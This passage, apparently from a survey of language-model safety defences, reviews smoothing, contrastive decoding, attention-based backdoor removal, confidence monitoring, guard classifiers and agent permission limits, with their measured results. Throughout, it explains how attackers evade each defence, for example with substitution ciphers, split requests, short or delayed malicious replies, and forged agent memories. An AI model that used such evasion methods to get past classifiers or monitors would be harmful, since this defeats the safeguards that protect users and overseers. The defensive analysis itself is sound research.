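Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, from the same team's companion paper, also relies on jailbreaks being fragile. Like SmoothLLM, it takes a vote over damaged copies of the prompt, but it first repairs each copy by correcting the spelling, translating, summarizing or paraphrasing. The damage is meant to break the jailbreak, and the repair is meant to restore the meaning of an honest request.

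The paper offers a guarantee. Let α be the chance that the model refuses one repaired copy of an attack, and *N* the number of copies. The vote blocks the attack with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ ½ + √( ln(1/ε) / (2*N*) ).

With ten copies and ε at 5%, the formula requires α to be at least 0.89, which is stricter than the value of about 0.70 from an exact calculation. With two copies, it requires α above 1, which is impossible, so it guarantees nothing for the fast two-copy version that the paper also tests. More importantly, the formula doesn't show that any real attack has a high α, and an attacker can look for prompts with a low one.

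The best version, which uses a small trained network to choose the repair, cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 20% on Vicuna-7B and from 56% to 12% on GPT-3.5. It cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 80% to 38% and from 64% to 31% on the same two models. When PAIR attacked the defended models directly, it succeeded 22% and 16% of the time, respectively. Accuracy on harmless instructions fell by 1.4 to 3.6 points across four models, whereas erase-and-check halved it on Vicuna.

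Using two copies raised the time per prompt from 0.7 to 1.6 seconds, and using ten raised it to 7.7. An attack that works through the prompt's meaning is the most likely to succeed, because the repair step is meant to preserve that meaning. Semantic smoothing, which uses similar rewriting, gave no average benefit in the 2026 audit of fluent jailbreaks.

### Correcting the model's predictions

Tong and colleagues designed Decayed Contrastive Decoding against their backdoor with triggers in two messages. A language model processes text in layers, and one can read a provisional prediction of the next token from a layer before the last. The defence looks at the last eight layers, picks the one that disagrees most with the final prediction, and subtracts its prediction. The intended score for a candidate token *x* is probably

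score(*x*) = log *p*(*x* at the final layer) − *E*(*t*) × log *p*(*x* at the earlier layer),

where *E*(*t*) shrinks exponentially as the reply gets longer. (The printed formula puts *E*(*t*) inside the logarithm, where it would change every token's score equally and leave their ranking the same.)

Suppose the backdoor makes the model refuse. The final layer gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.5 and "Sure" 0.4, and the earlier layer gives them 0.4 and 0.1. At full strength, the defence scores them 0.22 and 1.39, so the reply begins with "Sure". If the earlier layer's figures were swapped, "Sorry" would score 1.61 and "Sure" 0, and the defence would help the attacker. The defence therefore assumes that the attacker's reply is already visible in the earlier layer.

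Decayed Contrastive Decoding cut the attack success rate to 0.35% in the best case, with machine-optimized triggers on Mistral. In the worst case, with names as triggers and the most poisoned data, it cut the rate from 85.11% to 31.52%. ONION did better against rare-word triggers on Mistral but much worse against names. With 5% poisoning, more than half of the attacks triggered by names still worked against ONION, compared with 12.47% against Decayed Contrastive Decoding.

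The defence adds little computation because the model calculates the earlier layers anyway, and Tong and colleagues describe the loss in answer quality as slight. They introduced the decay to limit that loss, but it creates an obvious weakness because *E*(*t*) is below 1% after five tokens. The backdoor in these tests produced a refusal, which starts with the first word. A backdoor that answered normally for two sentences and then inserted false advice would probably get past the defence.

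### Spreading attention out again

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing the Trigger*, describe a defence called TIGS that works on the model's attention weights. They found that when a backdoor fires, a few parts of the model suddenly concentrate their attention on the trigger. They call this localized attention collapse and measure it with

collapse = log *n* − *H*,

where *n* is the number of ordinary words or word pieces a token can attend to, and *H* is the entropy of its attention over them. Evenly spread attention scores 0. With base-2 logarithms, putting all the attention on one of 64 tokens scores 6.

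TIGS leaves out punctuation and special markers, which attract a lot of attention in healthy models too. It then looks for extreme collapse in each attention head (one of many units that calculate attention in parallel) and flattens the suspicious weights. It does this only while the model reads the prompt.

In one experiment with TIGS, the median peak score was 2.14 for harmless inputs, 2.85 for inputs whose trigger failed, and 8.52 for successful attacks. So there is some locality, although it is inside the model. The experiments covered rare trigger words, injected prompts, manipulated reasoning and altered embeddings, but not triggers based on input length. TIGS might not detect a length trigger, because there is no token for attention to collapse onto.

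TIGS reduced the success rate of four backdoors in Llama 3 8B from 96–99% to 4–14% on mathematical problems. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 points, and response time rose by 12.9%. The defender needs access to the model's internals but does not need clean data or retraining. With 32,000-token inputs, however, TIGS altered 6.2% of harmless attention rows instead of about 0.5%, and accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.2%.

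Fan and colleagues also trained backdoors with a penalty for concentrated attention, which is a direct test of whether an attacker can do without locality:

| Strength of the penalty | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with TIGS | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 10.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 28.4% | 76.2% |
| 1 | 68.2% | 62.4% | 71.5% |
| 5 | 47.9% | 47.9% | 61.2% |

At a penalty of 1, TIGS stops hardly any attacks, but the attacker has lost 30 points of attack success and 10 points of clean accuracy, which a buyer might notice. Concentrated attention seems to be an easy way for a backdoor to work, but an attacker can also put the malicious behaviour in other parts of the model. When Fan and colleagues also tampered with the routing in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized subnetworks, 64.2% of attacks survived TIGS.

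### Recognizing a memorized reply

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ignores the prompt and monitors the probability the model assigns to each token it writes. It stops the reply if ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%.

This works because many backdoors train the model to give one fixed reply. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and the model goes through the data three times, it trains on the attacker's reply 3,000 times and on each ordinary answer only three times. The model then reproduces the attacker's reply from memory, whereas an ordinary answer usually contains points where several different words would fit.

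The kind of trigger hardly affects ConfGuard's detection rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, it detected between 93% and 100% of attacks in the main tests, whether the trigger was a rare word, a grammatical template, or the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. On one dataset of questions about social situations, it detected 99.43% of attacks on average, compared with 3.93% for ONION. ConfGuard needs only the probability of each chosen token, and it raised the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

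False alarms varied much more. The average on that dataset was 1.65%, but the full version of *ConfGuard* (2025) reports a setting in which Qwen set off the alarm on 60.12% of clean inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data contained similar questions, which made its predictions unusually confident. A request for the exact text of a famous speech might cause a false alarm for the same reason.

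Detection also depends on how thoroughly the model has memorized the reply. On one dataset, the detection rate approached 100% only when the attacker had poisoned about 15% of the data. The researchers didn't test attackers who try to evade ConfGuard, which looks fairly easy to do. A malicious reply shorter than ten tokens would escape detection, and so would a backdoor that gives a different harmful answer to every question, as AdvBDGen's does.

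### Classifiers that judge meaning

A classifier can label a prompt or answer as harmful without identifying which words make it so. For the chatbot that must not reveal the endings of detective novels, a classifier could check whether the answer names the murderer. This works only if the harm is recognizable somewhere in the text the classifier reads.

Guard models differ widely in how they balance misses against false alarms. In Lin, Niu and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the harmless AlpacaEval prompts but missed 82% of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts that had worked on Qwen2.5. GuardReasoner missed 35% of the same attacks but flagged 38% of the harmless prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool, but Llama Guard 4's detection rate ranged from 49% to 100% depending on the attack.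 *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that a version of Llama Guard rejected 1.83% of 1,805 harmless prompts.

*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found them vulnerable to prompts encoded with simple ciphers. Some, including the ShieldGemma series, also blocked far too much safe text. According to *Conf-Guard* (2026), which is unrelated to ConfGuard, most classifiers judge one turn at a time and can't use the conversation history. *HE-Guardrail* cites evidence that even guards that read the whole session are vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

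Checking the model's answer can catch some disguised requests, because the reply may still be openly harmful. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a first design that protected the model only when a classifier flagged the prompt. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those prompts accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The new design drops the classifier and adds delimiters and a safety reminder to every prompt. The model then rereads its own answer in a fresh context that doesn't include the attacker's text.

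| Model and defence | Success with fixed prompts | Success with up to ten adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Most of the rise on Qwen came from having more attempts. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who never saw the replies beat the layered defence on 41, and one who read them beat it on 48. The difference between the two models probably reflects how well each recognizes its own harmful answers. Refusals of safe questions that resemble harmful ones rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The prompt changes caused most of these refusals, so checking only the answer might be a better trade-off.

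An answer can also look harmless on its own. Suppose a reader asks the chatbot to call each suspect by the name of a flower, and it replies that the tulip did it. Only someone who has read the question knows who the tulip is. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that attackers used substitutions like this against an earlier Anthropic system, which checked prompts and answers separately. Other attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them through a long text and told the model to put them together. It would be hard to isolate those pieces by masking, but the request often becomes recognizable once the model reassembles it.

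The new classifier therefore reads the answer, as the model writes it, together with the conversation. People paid to break the system found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time, so these counts alone are weak evidence. The four attacks that worked on every test question against the old system took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only one found against the new system took 100 hours, which also suggests that the new system is harder to break.

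Running a large classifier on all traffic took 50% more compute than the old design. In the final version, a classifier that needs very little compute screens all traffic using the model's internal activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This reduced compute more than fortyfold compared with the single large classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to get past it, nobody found one method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

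This is the strongest result against adaptive attacks among the defences in this section, but the classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers that had to judge every kind of harm would probably raise more false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts working outside the bounty programme broke an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort. But attacks that disguise the text can make the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

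Classifiers like these are less useful when the attacker wants something that isn't obviously harmful. If a backdoor makes a model call a bad film good, or refuse a harmless request, the output looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Limiting what an agent can do

The software around a language model can enforce the boundary between instructions and data that the model lacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice. Before the agent reads any emails or files, the software records that this task permits one payment, to Alice. If text in a file then causes the agent to try to pay Mallory, the software blocks the payment or asks the user to confirm it.

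The check doesn't depend on how the attack works. The payment to Mallory would break the rule whether it was caused by one sentence, ten scattered fragments or a backdoor triggered by input length. The design assumes that someone can state in advance what the task permits, and that untrusted text can't change those permissions.

These defences make the software less flexible. If Alice's account number is in a file, the software has to trust that file, look the number up elsewhere or ask the user. Frequent questions annoy people, who may start approving requests without reading them. The rules also have to cover what leaves the system. The Back-Reveal backdoor hid its leak in a search request, so it would have needed only permission to search.

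*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes a related check for attacks that plant forged reasoning in an agent's memory. The check verifies what happened instead of judging whether a note looks suspicious. With GPT-4o, reworded forgeries succeeded in 295 of 300 trials without a defence, in all 300 with an existing filter called SENTINEL, and in none with the new check. But the forgeries were adapted to get past SENTINEL, so an attacker who had studied the new check might do better.

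Permission limits are least useful when the attack stays within what the user has allowed. Even if a recruiter's agent can only read CVs and rank candidates, an invented degree can still move someone to the top of the list. These limits also don't help much against a jailbreak that seeks only a written answer, because the chatbot is allowed to write answers.
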